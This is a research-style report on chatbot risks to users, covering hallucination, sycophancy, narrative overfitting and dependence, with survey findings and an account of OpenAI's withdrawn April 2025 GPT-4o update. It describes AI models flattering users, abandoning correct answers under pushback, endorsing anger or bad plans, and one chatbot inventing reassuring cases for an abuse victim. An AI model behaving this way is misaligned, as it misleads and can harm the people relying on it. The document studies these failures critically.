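# Perceived and actual risks of conversational AI to its users

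## Background: four risks and three ways of noticing them

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, use a large language model to answer in dialogue. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use chatbots to look up facts, draft text and study, and also to talk through quarrels, health worries and loneliness. These uses carry risks, which can be described as perceived or actual. Perceived risk is what users notice or worry about. Actual risk is how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, as measured by experiments, trials or logs of conversations.

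Perceived and actual risks can differ. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025), a review of the risks to individual users, cites a survey in which 70% of users called ChatGPT helpful and 10% reported that following its guidance had harmed them. The 10% includes only people who noticed a harm and attributed it to the chatbot. Someone who lost a friend after taking bad advice but still thinks the advice was good would probably have called ChatGPT helpful.

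This report covers four risks to users of conversational AI: false statements (hallucination), excessive agreement (sycophancy), stories that fit a one-sided account too neatly (narrative overfitting), and reliance that becomes hard to reduce (dependence). Some are much easier for users to notice than others. The way companies train chatbots partly explains these risks, especially sycophancy.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

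A large language model learns statistical patterns from vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Given a sequence of words, it assigns a probability to each word that could come next. The system picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the model produces an end marker. Many chatbots can now search the web or use other tools, but the basic procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true.

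A model fresh from this stage, called a base model, is good at continuing text and unreliable at following instructions. Developers therefore train it further. An influential recipe came from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. Preference training then took three steps:

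1. The contractors compared several answers to the same prompt and ranked them.
2. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which answer the contractors would prefer, and to express the prediction as a score.
3. The assistant produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the assistant towards answers with high scores.

The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Preference training can therefore reduce the risk that users are given made-up information, even if it adds to another risk.

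### Why preference training can reward agreement

The reward model learns which answers raters prefer, and these are usually but not always the true or wise ones. If raters even slightly prefer answers that share the user's view, the model will score answers higher for agreeing with the user.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how the procedure above, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can turn a modest difference in scores into a strong habit. In the paper's idealised model, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), where β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose a base model endorses a user's false belief half the time and corrects it half the time, and every endorsement scores one point more than every correction. After training, the model endorses the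 belief 73% of the time if β is 1, and 95% of the time if β is 3. The effect nearly vanishes if the base model hardly ever endorsed the belief.

Shapira and his co-authors tested whether real reward models have such a tilt. They took factual questions in which the user voiced a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On average, correcting answers scored higher on most questions, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40%. Optimisation amplifies whichever tilt the scores already have, so selecting the best-scoring answer from a larger pool made sycophancy more common where agreement scored higher and rarer on the other questions.

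The suspicion goes back at least to 2021, when Ajeya Cotra warned in a blog post, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, that training on human judgments could produce answers that appeal to raters but are flawed. Researchers demonstrated sycophancy in language models in 2022 and 2023. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that Google's PaLM models agreed more with users' opinions as the models grew larger, and that instruction tuning (training on tasks phrased as instructions) increased this agreement further. Models would even endorse a wrong sum if the user did, although they rejected it when the user gave no opinion.

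*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. The researchers used GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, then calculated which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthfulness. The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower almost half the time.

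Even then, preference training was not the only suspected cause. Sharma's group found sycophancy in Claude 2 before that stage began, and during it some forms increased while others did not. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of fairly small open models, from base model to release, and found that two sycophantic behaviours appear at different stages. Deference to a claim in the question ("I think the answer is B") is present in every base model, before any preference training. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects is largely absent from base models but present in every version after further training.

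The most recent study of the ratings also suggests a smaller role for human raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three large datasets. The preferred answer was more often the more validating one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result, and much of the lean appeared where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right. But on moral and interpersonal claims that an automated grader judged invalid, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open site where users choose between two answers, favoured validation by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset collected across five countries, leaned 2.3 points against it. So it matters a lot who does the rating and what they think they are rating. Inappropriate agreement can also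 increase after the rating stage. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised it by about seven points across 14 models.

### The four risks

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Later training often fails to fix this because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so models score higher by guessing, as students do in exams.

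Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the evidence supports. Factual sycophancy concerns questions with a known answer. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the model apologised and changed its answer to India.

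Social sycophancy is unwarranted affirmation of the user's actions, views or self-image. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the term, gives the example of someone who found no bins in a park, hung their rubbish on a tree branch and asked whether that was wrong. Human readers said it was, because visitors should take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o said it wasn't and called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

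Researchers have not settled on one definition of sycophancy, which *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) calls a "fragmented construct". Human sycophants flatter the powerful for gain, but chatbots have no such plan, and *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces their behaviour to training data, training goals and design choices. The paper also distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination, because a sycophantic answer can be factually accurate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts warmth, politeness or genuine agreement as sycophancy only if the answer also gives up some independent judgment or needed correction.

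Sycophancy includes both flattery, which is open praise, and agreement, which is siding with the user in substance, including by leaving out the other side. The two can occur separately. A chatbot can call a plan brilliant and then list its flaws, or it can endorse a bad plan in a neutral tone. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured only praise, comparing it with what the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability would justify. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of answers about moral reasoning, where no answer key exists, compared with 1.3% in economics and 0.3% in chemistry.

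Narrative overfitting means fitting an increasingly coherent story to the few, selected facts a user has given, so that the story accounts for those facts but gives a poor picture of what is actually happening. The phrase is not an established research term. It is borrowed from statistics, where a curve overfits when it passes through every data point, including random variation, and then predicts the next point poorly.

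Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a colleague left her off an email and went quiet when she entered the room. The chatbot suggests that the colleague may feel threatened by her, and she remembers two more slights that fit this explanation. The conversation omits the fact that the mailing list was out of date and that the colleague once covered her shift. Each reply may be a reasonable reading of what she wrote, but the story gradually becomes less accurate. In extreme cases, users have developed delusions during such conversations. Perhaps the closest published term for this pattern is "affirmative narration", from *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, which analyses how chatbot dialogues use familiar story templates to affirm users and sometimes to isolate them.

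Dependence is reliance that the user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces their own skills, judgment or relationships. It may be cognitive, as with a student who can no longer start an essay without a chatbot's outline, or emotional, as with someone who turns to a chatbot after every bad day and has stopped calling friends. Frequent use alone, such as an accountant's daily use of a spreadsheet, is not dependence. Wang and Kantarcioglu list both forms among the risks to users, but some of the evidence they cite for the cognitive form is a correlation between heavy use of AI tools and weaker critical thinking. This doesn't establish whether heavy use weakens critical thinking or people with weaker critical thinking use the tools more.

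### Three senses of perceiving a risk

"Users do not see the risk" can mean at least three things: that they do not name it when asked what worries them, do not detect it in a given conversation, or do not believe it applies to them.

A person can notice a risk in one of these ways and miss it in another. For example, a man might tell a pollster that chatbots flatter people, then that evening find a chatbot fair-minded when it warmly endorses his plan to leave his job. Asked whether flattery might have swayed him, he might say that he sees through it. He knows about the risk in general but misses an instance of it and believes he is immune. Conversely, a user who would never list sycophancy in a survey may notice and dislike it in a chatbot's reply.

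Each sense needs its own kind of study. An open survey question measures naming, and the answers depend partly on what the news has covered lately. Measuring detection requires conversations in which the researcher already knows whether the answer was sycophantic, so a low figure for naming is weak evidence about detection. A study of whether people exempt themselves has to ask about the respondent as well as about other users.

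Users who detect sycophancy do not necessarily object to it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions and found that some users spotted sycophancy by comparing chatbots and testing whether answers stayed consistent, and that people facing trauma, mental health struggles or isolation often sought affirming answers on purpose. Reddit users who discuss chatbots are probably more alert to sycophancy than most users, so the study shows that detection is possible but not how common it is.

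### Why some risks are easier to notice

A user can look up a date that the AI gives, and one reliable source that contradicts it is enough to show that it is false. Users can check factual sycophancy the same way, because the answer to a question like which country produced the most rice in 2020 does not depend on what the user believes.

Users have no such check for unwarranted approval of a decision, because no reference work lists whether a person was right to walk out of a family dinner. They also see only one answer, and nothing in it shows them that different advice would have raised the question of how the evening looked to the sister. Cheng and colleagues similarly point out that research methods that compare an answer with a ground truth miss sycophancy wherever there is no ground truth, so it may go unnoticed until it has done harm.

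The user's purpose makes this worse. People often bring a conflict to a chatbot to get an outside view, as Cheng (2025) notes in a later preprint, and they can mistake an answer that repeats their own view for independent confirmation. Such an answer is also pleasant to read. When people talk to each other, a bystander might show doubt, but Du and colleagues observe that sycophantic exchanges with a chatbot usually happen one-to-one.

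Researchers can partly overcome the problem by comparing many answers. Cheng's team put 3,027 open-ended personal questions to eight models and compared the replies with human ones. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of cases and the humans in 60%. No individual user could have seen that difference from a single conversation. The researchers note that the human replies are a baseline, not a standard of correctness. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

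Narrative overfitting is even harder to check because the user supplied the evidence. Every detail in the story about the hostile colleague is accurate, but the user left out facts that would correct the story, often without knowing that they mattered.

Dependence may be hard to notice because it develops over time. It doesn't show in any single answer, and each use may be sensible on its own. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Okoli and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems about bad experiences with chatbots. Its framework separates harms that people feel at once, such as distress at an insulting reply, from harms that become apparent only over a longer period, such as social isolation. The study did not focus on measuring the timing, so it gives a reason to expect that dependence is hard to see but does not prove it.

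The argument from checkability has limits. Users may not check a fact even when they can, and invented court cases have fooled people who could have looked them up. Open flattery is easy to see even when nobody can say what the right advice would have been. The Reddit users in the study by Noshin and colleagues built their own checks where none existed, but doing this takes effort, and users must first suspect that something is wrong.

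## What 81,000 users said they worry about

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, shows which risks users name when asked. For one week in December 2025, the company, which makes Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. The 80,508 people who accepted came from 159 countries and answered in 70 languages.

A version of Claude conducted the interviews, asking a fixed list of questions and adding follow-ups based on each person's answers. Anthropic had first tried this interviewer on 1,250 professionals. It asked about hopes first ("If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?") and later asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude then sorted the answers into categories. Each person was assigned one main hope but could have several concerns,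 so the shares of concerns below add up to more than 100%. People voiced 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11% voiced none.

| Concern | Share of interviewees | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | Hallucinations, fake citations, time spent checking |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% | Unemployment, stagnant wages |
| Autonomy and agency | 21.9% | AI deciding without oversight, people becoming passive |
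| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% | Lost skills, weaker critical thinking |
| Governance | 14.7% | Missing laws, unclear liability |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | Deepfakes, propaganda |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% | Tracking, misuse of data |
| Malicious use | 13.0% | Scams, cyberattacks, weapons |
| Meaning and creativity | 11.7% | Devalued human expression |
| Overrestriction | 11.7% | Paternalistic filters, blocked requests |
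| Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2% | Isolation, compulsive use |
| Sycophancy | 10.8% | Too much agreement, encouraged delusions |
| Existential risk | 6.7% | Uncontrollable AI, extinction |

False answers ranked first among users' worries and sycophancy ranked twelfth out of thirteen, which we would expect if people mostly notice problems they can check. Slightly more people complained that AI is too restricted than that it is too agreeable.

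However, the order depends a good deal on how Anthropic drew the categories. Dependence, as defined above, falls into two of them, "cognitive atrophy" and "wellbeing and dependency". Some people raised both, so between 16.3% and 27.5% raised at least one. At the top of that range, dependence would be the most common concern.

Anthropic had no category for narrative overfitting, but some interviewees described something like it. One American said that Claude had reinforced an "inaccurate view" of the problems in their family and should have been more critical. Anthropic classified this as sycophancy. A researcher recalled "a large, slow hallucination", a series of confident answers that were consistent with each other but whose errors accumulated. Anthropic classified this as unreliability.

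The wording of the question also matters, because asking how AI might develop encourages people to think about society and the future. A user annoyed by a chatbot's flattery that morning might still have answered with mass unemployment. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which dangers come to mind than of what users notice in a conversation.

The percentages also don't measure how serious people think a danger is. Anthropic notes that unreliability often came up alongside other concerns and was not the person's main worry. Fewer people mentioned jobs than unreliability, but concern about jobs was the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall.

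The interviewees were also volunteers who still used one company's product, Claude, so people who had given up on it after a bad experience were probably missing. Anthropic points out that asking about hopes first may have made the conversations more positive, and that some people may have put less effort into the later questions. The interviewer was a version of Claude, which may have led some people to soften their criticism.

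### Emotional support and fear of dependence

In a second analysis, Anthropic searched each full interview for five pairs of benefits and harms, including emotional support and emotional dependence. Of the people interviewed, 16% described support as a benefit, 12% described dependence as a harm, and 22% mentioned at least one, so about 6% mentioned both (16 + 12 − 22). If the two were unrelated, only about 2% would have mentioned both (12% of 16%).

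This threefold difference was the largest among the five pairs. Put another way, more than a third of people who valued emotional support also worried about dependence, compared with about 7% of everyone else. People who use chatbots for comfort seem far more aware of this risk than other users.

An interview that asks for a hope and then for threats to that hope could produce such a pattern by itself. Anthropic replies that the effect should then be about equally strong for every pair, whereas it ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times chance. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that most people never brought up their emotional life, and those who did had more occasion to mention both sides of it. The overlap also can't show whether seeking support leads to dependence.

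Some of the fear came from experience. Of all interviewees, 5% had seen emotional dependence first-hand, and 7% only expected it. A graduate student had started telling Claude things they couldn't tell their partner, and said it felt like "an emotional affair". A user in South Korea fell out with a friend and talked to Claude about it rather than to the friend. After the friendship ended, the user called turning to Claude "a stupid choice".

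In the interviews, 17% of users raised concerns about cognitive atrophy, and a little under half of them had seen it happen. Teachers were more likely to have seen signs of it (24%) than students (16%) or tradespeople (4%). Anthropic presumes that the teachers were describing their students.

### How the ranking changes with the question

Complaints on Reddit rank in a similar order, with false and unreliable answers even further ahead. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. The researchers used a language model to sort the complaints into the seven categories of a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. On a test set of 200 items, the model chose the same category as human coders 87% of the time.

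The chatbot's validity and reliability accounted for 58% of the reported risks, including invented sources, erratic performance and misunderstood requests. Only 6% concerned safety, a category that included emotional over-reliance and the encouragement of harmful behaviour. The 58% is a share of complaints and Anthropic's 26.7% is a share of people, so the gap between them means little, but these concerns rank in the same order in both studies. Li and colleagues suggest that people mostly report problems they notice immediately in daily use, such as factual errors and outages.

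The NIST framework has no category for sycophancy, so the researchers filed complaints about it under different categories. One user remarked that Gemini would eventually agree that eggs are a dairy product if you insisted. This is a clear case of factual sycophancy, but the researchers filed it under security, as an example of users manipulating a chatbot. They filed another user's complaint, that ChatGPT helps people justify bad behaviour and "identify everyone else as the problem", under safety. As a result, readers can't tell from the categories how often Reddit users complained about sycophancy.

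People who turn to chatbots for emotional support bring up sycophancy much more often. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used chatbots this way at least once a week. The participants kept a diary for two weeks, most shared transcripts of their chats, and all gave an interview. Twelve raised sycophancy as a concern, and thirteen raised misleading or inappropriate advice. None of the listed interview questions mentioned sycophancy.

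Participants often connected AI's tendency to agree with them to dependence. One called instant feedback without judgment "sort of addicting". Others worried that a system that never challenged them could help them deceive themselves, and some suspected that companies avoid disagreement because it might drive customers away.

Half of 24 people can't be generalized to all chatbot users, especially since the participants were mostly young and lived in the UK. Two weeks of diary questions had also prompted them to think about trust, and the interviews asked whether the AI had recently surprised them, for better or worse, which gave them a chance to mention flattery. Still, the result suggests that sycophancy ranks low in Anthropic's study partly because most people there were thinking about work, the economy or society. People have less reason to worry that a chatbot will take their side when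 they ask it for help with something like a spreadsheet.

The transcripts give some support to the participants' concern. The researchers saw strong agreeableness in the chats of six people, including replies that opened with "You've hit the nail on the head". They saw compliments and encouragement in the chats of sixteen. The researchers did not judge whether each compliment was deserved, so much of this may have been appropriate.

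Dependence also ranks higher when people can pick it from a list. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the Anthropic Public Record, a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over conducted in November and December 2025. Unlike the interviews, it included people who don't use AI, and the results were weighted to match the US population. When asked which of 20 possible harms concerned them, 64% of respondents marked job losses, 56% cognitive dependency (people becoming unable to think for themselves), and 52% misinformation.

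The 56% figure here shows that most Americans find the idea of cognitive dependence familiar and at least a little troubling. It is not directly comparable with the 16.3% of Claude users who raised cognitive atrophy in the interviews, because people recognise a danger on a list more easily than they think of it unaided, and the survey counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

### Frequent users worry less

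The heaviest users of chatbots tend to see less risk in them. *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 123 people in the US in December 2024 about how likely chatbots were to produce various kinds of bad output, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The median score was 3 for misinformation and unhelpful answers, 2 for discrimination and 1.5 for offensive language.

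The researchers then used a statistical method to group participants with similar answers. In the group that trusted chatbots and saw the least risk, 75% used them more than once a week, compared with 41% in the most sceptical group. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, frequent users had about three times the odds of belonging to the trusting group.

This may be because people relax as they get used to chatbots, or because people who distrust chatbots use them less. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations, and with 123 participants the size of the effect is very uncertain. A large minority of the sceptics still used chatbots often.

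Tolsdorf and colleagues left over-reliance out of their survey because users may not consciously recognise it or be able to describe it. They didn't ask about sycophancy either. Politeness counted in a chatbot's favour, as a form of fairness, and the confident group gave it the highest ratings. The study therefore shows that frequent users are less worried about false or offensive output, but not how they feel about sycophancy or over-reliance.

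The Public Record fills part of this gap with a much larger sample. Among people who used AI at work every day, 46% worried about cognitive dependency, compared with 62% of those who never used it at work. Anthropic also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not worry.

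These figures imply that roughly a quarter of Americans would feel significant disruption, and that somewhat more than half of this group were not worried about dependency. Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly about the future. That fits the people who worry but hardly use AI. It is less reassuring that many of the people who already rely on AI don't see a problem.

They may be right, since heavy use alone is not dependence. The survey did not measure whether anyone's skills or judgment had suffered, so its results don't show which users have correctly judged themselves safe and which have missed a growing problem.

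### How users spot sycophancy

Reddit discussions show in more detail how some users detect sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues searched the ChatGPT forum for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

The most obvious sign of sycophancy was stock praise, and users complained about replies that opened by calling an ordinary question beautiful or phenomenal. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup tested it by proposing business ideas they knew were weak, and it supported every one. Some noticed that ChatGPT reversed its position when they rephrased a question, or that it told them they were right whenever they objected, even when they were wrong.

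These methods detect different problems. Users can recognize flattery by its stock praise and learn to skip it, as one commenter did by going straight to the content. But skipping praise doesn't help when the chatbot wrongly agrees with what the user says. Testing it with a bad idea reveals this, but only if the user already knows the idea is bad.

Some users tried to prevent the problem by hiding what they wanted to hear. One explained that asking ChatGPT whether bananas might be making them unwell leads it to suggest an allergy, whereas asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas gets a more balanced answer. This is harder to do with a personal conflict, because the user has to describe it and will usually do so from their own side.

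The researchers also counted keywords to estimate how common different reactions were. Serious concerns about sycophancy made up about 9.5% of the discussion, and positive feelings towards it or related behaviour made up about 10%. Advice on custom instructions to reduce it made up 8%, and worries about addiction 1.4%. These are rough estimates from a collection the researchers had selected for the topic, but they suggest that people who talk about sycophancy disagree about whether it is bad.

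Users sometimes recognized flattery only after it had harmed them. ChatGPT's encouragement convinced one user that a project would succeed. The user lost all motivation and gave up after learning that others saw this encouragement as mere people-pleasing.

### Whether users think the risk applies to them

To learn whether people exempt themselves from a risk, researchers also have to ask them about the risk to other people. Pew Research Center (2026) did something similar in February 2026, when it asked 5,119 US adults what impact they expected AI to have on society and on them personally. But the question was about AI in general, and people's answers could easily depend on their beliefs about jobs or politics, so a difference between the two answers would not show that people consider themselves immune to flattery or dependence.

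In interviews by Volpato and colleagues, 21 of the 24 participants felt that they controlled their conversations with the chatbot, and most said they judged its answers for themselves. Many held users primarily responsible for the consequences of harmful answers. Eleven wanted stronger links to human support to protect vulnerable people, and some advised against chatbots for people with severe depression or schizophrenia.

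This could mean that participants saw themselves as safer than others. It could also be an accurate judgment, because the study excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health. The researchers add that most participants took the question about responsibility to be about users in general, and might have answered differently if asked about harm to themselves. Half the group had, after all, expressed concern about sycophancy and growing dependent.

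Seventeen participants trusted the chatbot more as they learned to shape its replies. One liked it because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". Instructions like these can make a chatbot more useful, and some people use them to ask for criticism. But they can also remove the disagreement that would have alerted the user to a mistake.

### How far the fear of false answers is justified

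Of the fears that Anthropic examined in detail, the fear of unreliable answers was one of those most often based on personal experience. 37% of interviewees said at some point that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions. (This is higher than the 26.7% in the ranking because it covers the entire interview.) Of those who raised this concern, 79% had experienced the problem themselves, compared with 46% for cognitive atrophy and about 40% for emotional dependence.

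Nearly half of all lawyers in the study had come across unreliable answers first-hand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rates of better decisions thanks to AI. Both can be true if people check the answers, but checking takes time. Seventeen percent of all interviewees had found AI's time savings illusory, in some cases because they had to verify so much.

The interviews can't provide an error rate, because people report only the mistakes they caught. A lawyer who finds a fake citation has lost some time but is no longer in danger from it. If users get better at catching errors, they will report more of them while suffering less harm, and the reverse could happen if they stop checking.

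Checking a few answers can also make people too trusting of answers they haven't checked. Eleven participants in the study by Volpato and colleagues had grown more confident in the chatbot after verifying what it told them, for instance because it matched a doctor's advice. But much of what people discuss with a chatbot in private can't be checked this way. One participant had broken off contact with an abusive relative and was afraid that the relative would come looking for them. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in this situation and that their abusers had found or harassed none of them. It had no such cases to draw on. The reply was a false statement of fact, the kind of error users say they fear most, and it was also what a frightened person would want to hear.

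## The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. Users complained, and the company withdrew the update within days. Unlike surveys about chatbots in general, this episode shows how people reacted to a sycophantic one, first in a small test and then across a service with 500 million weekly users.

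OpenAI published two posts explaining what had happened. The software developer Simon Willison called the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and gave far more detail. Willison (2025) compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug".

### What OpenAI changed

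OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each one, it tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. During training, OpenAI scored the model's answers on several reward signals, including whether they were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

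To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a flattering answer scores one point less than a balanced one on the primary signal but two points more on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total and the thumbs signal for 20%, the balanced answer leads by 0.4 points. If the primary signal's share drops to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery. A change that looks harmless alone can therefore do damage when another change shifts the balance in the same direction.

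OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish the actual weights of the reward signals or say that it had retrained the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the problem went away. The thumbs data probably contributed, but the posts don't establish how much.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions without involving users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing it as a risk in GPT-4o for some time.

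OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users received the new version while others kept the old one. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and how people used ChatGPT. The results suggested that users liked the update.

The only warning came from employees who chat with each new model before launch, a procedure OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few expert testers felt uneasy about it. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

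The A/B test was badly suited to detecting sycophancy because OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the update and to help judge it. If people tend to reward answers that take their side, a sycophantic model will score higher in both training and testing. More participants would have made the result more precise but no better at detecting sycophancy. The thumbs-up rates in Claude conversations, discussed below, also bear on whether people have this tendency.

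### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. It did not announce the update, because it expected users to find the change fairly subtle.

Many people noticed anyway and shared screenshots of ChatGPT's replies, which the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* described as laughable and sometimes worrisome. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that ChatGPT called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine".

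By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation) to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The praise was the most noticeable problem, but OpenAI listed more serious ones. The model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. These are forms of agreement, which may be harder to notice than praise. A person furious with their brother may well notice being called a visionary, yet find nothing odd in a reply that endorses their anger.

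Users liked the update in the A/B test but complained about it a few days later. This could happen if most people were mildly pleased and a minority were alarmed. The minority would have little effect on an average but would be visible on social media, where people who enjoyed the compliments had little reason to post about them. OpenAI published neither the A/B results nor the number of complaints, so nobody outside the company can tell how large either group was.

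Repetition may also have played a part. Compliments can be pleasant at first but become tiresome when repeated throughout the day, especially in response to mundane questions. This fits OpenAI's explanation in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Whether anyone would have noticed a milder version

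A milder version of the April update would probably have stayed in use much longer. The update passed the offline evaluations and the A/B test even though its replies were extreme enough for strangers to laugh at. OpenAI withdrew it because of the reaction after release, which depended heavily on how absurd the praise was. A model that gave no compliments but took the user's side a little more often would have produced few screenshots worth sharing.

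Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots with human advisers and found that less conspicuous sycophancy was common, but they needed thousands of questions to show it.

Some people would still have noticed. A few of OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong without being told what to look for, and the Reddit users described above were still catching ChatGPT agreeing with bad ideas months after the rollback. But such complaints are hard to assess without evidence as clear as the April 2025 screenshots. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reported that some users found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, while the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Neither the tests nor the users' impressions are enough to settle the matter.

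### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made its new model GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers.

The protesters were asking for the ordinary GPT-4o, not the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier. But even the ordinary version had a reputation for people-pleasing, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) noted.

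In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag on X, from 381 accounts, between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Most of the remaining posts fitted none of the researchers' categories.

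Some users had named their chatbot and felt that it could not survive a change of model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another said that ChatGPT had saved them from anxiety and depression. A creative professional called GPT-4o a business partner and its sudden removal a "huge blow". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared Japanese- and English-speaking users and reported similarly mixed comments. One Japanese user had "cried all morning", while an English speaker complained that the new version reasoned poorly and contradicted itself.

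Part of the anger was about having no say. Among the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also used the language of rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of other posts. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced", 52% did. Expressions of grief showed no clear pattern of this kind. Some overlap is expected because choice and rights are closely related, and 31 posts is a very small sample. Still, the result suggests that objections to how OpenAI made the change were not just another way of expressing attachment.

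The protest continued after GPT-4o returned. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. An OpenAI employee wrote on X in November that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model" and that they hoped it would die soon.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag, in 38 languages, up to the end of March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort them into categories. This sorting identified 22,879 posts that gave one or two reasons for keeping GPT-4o.

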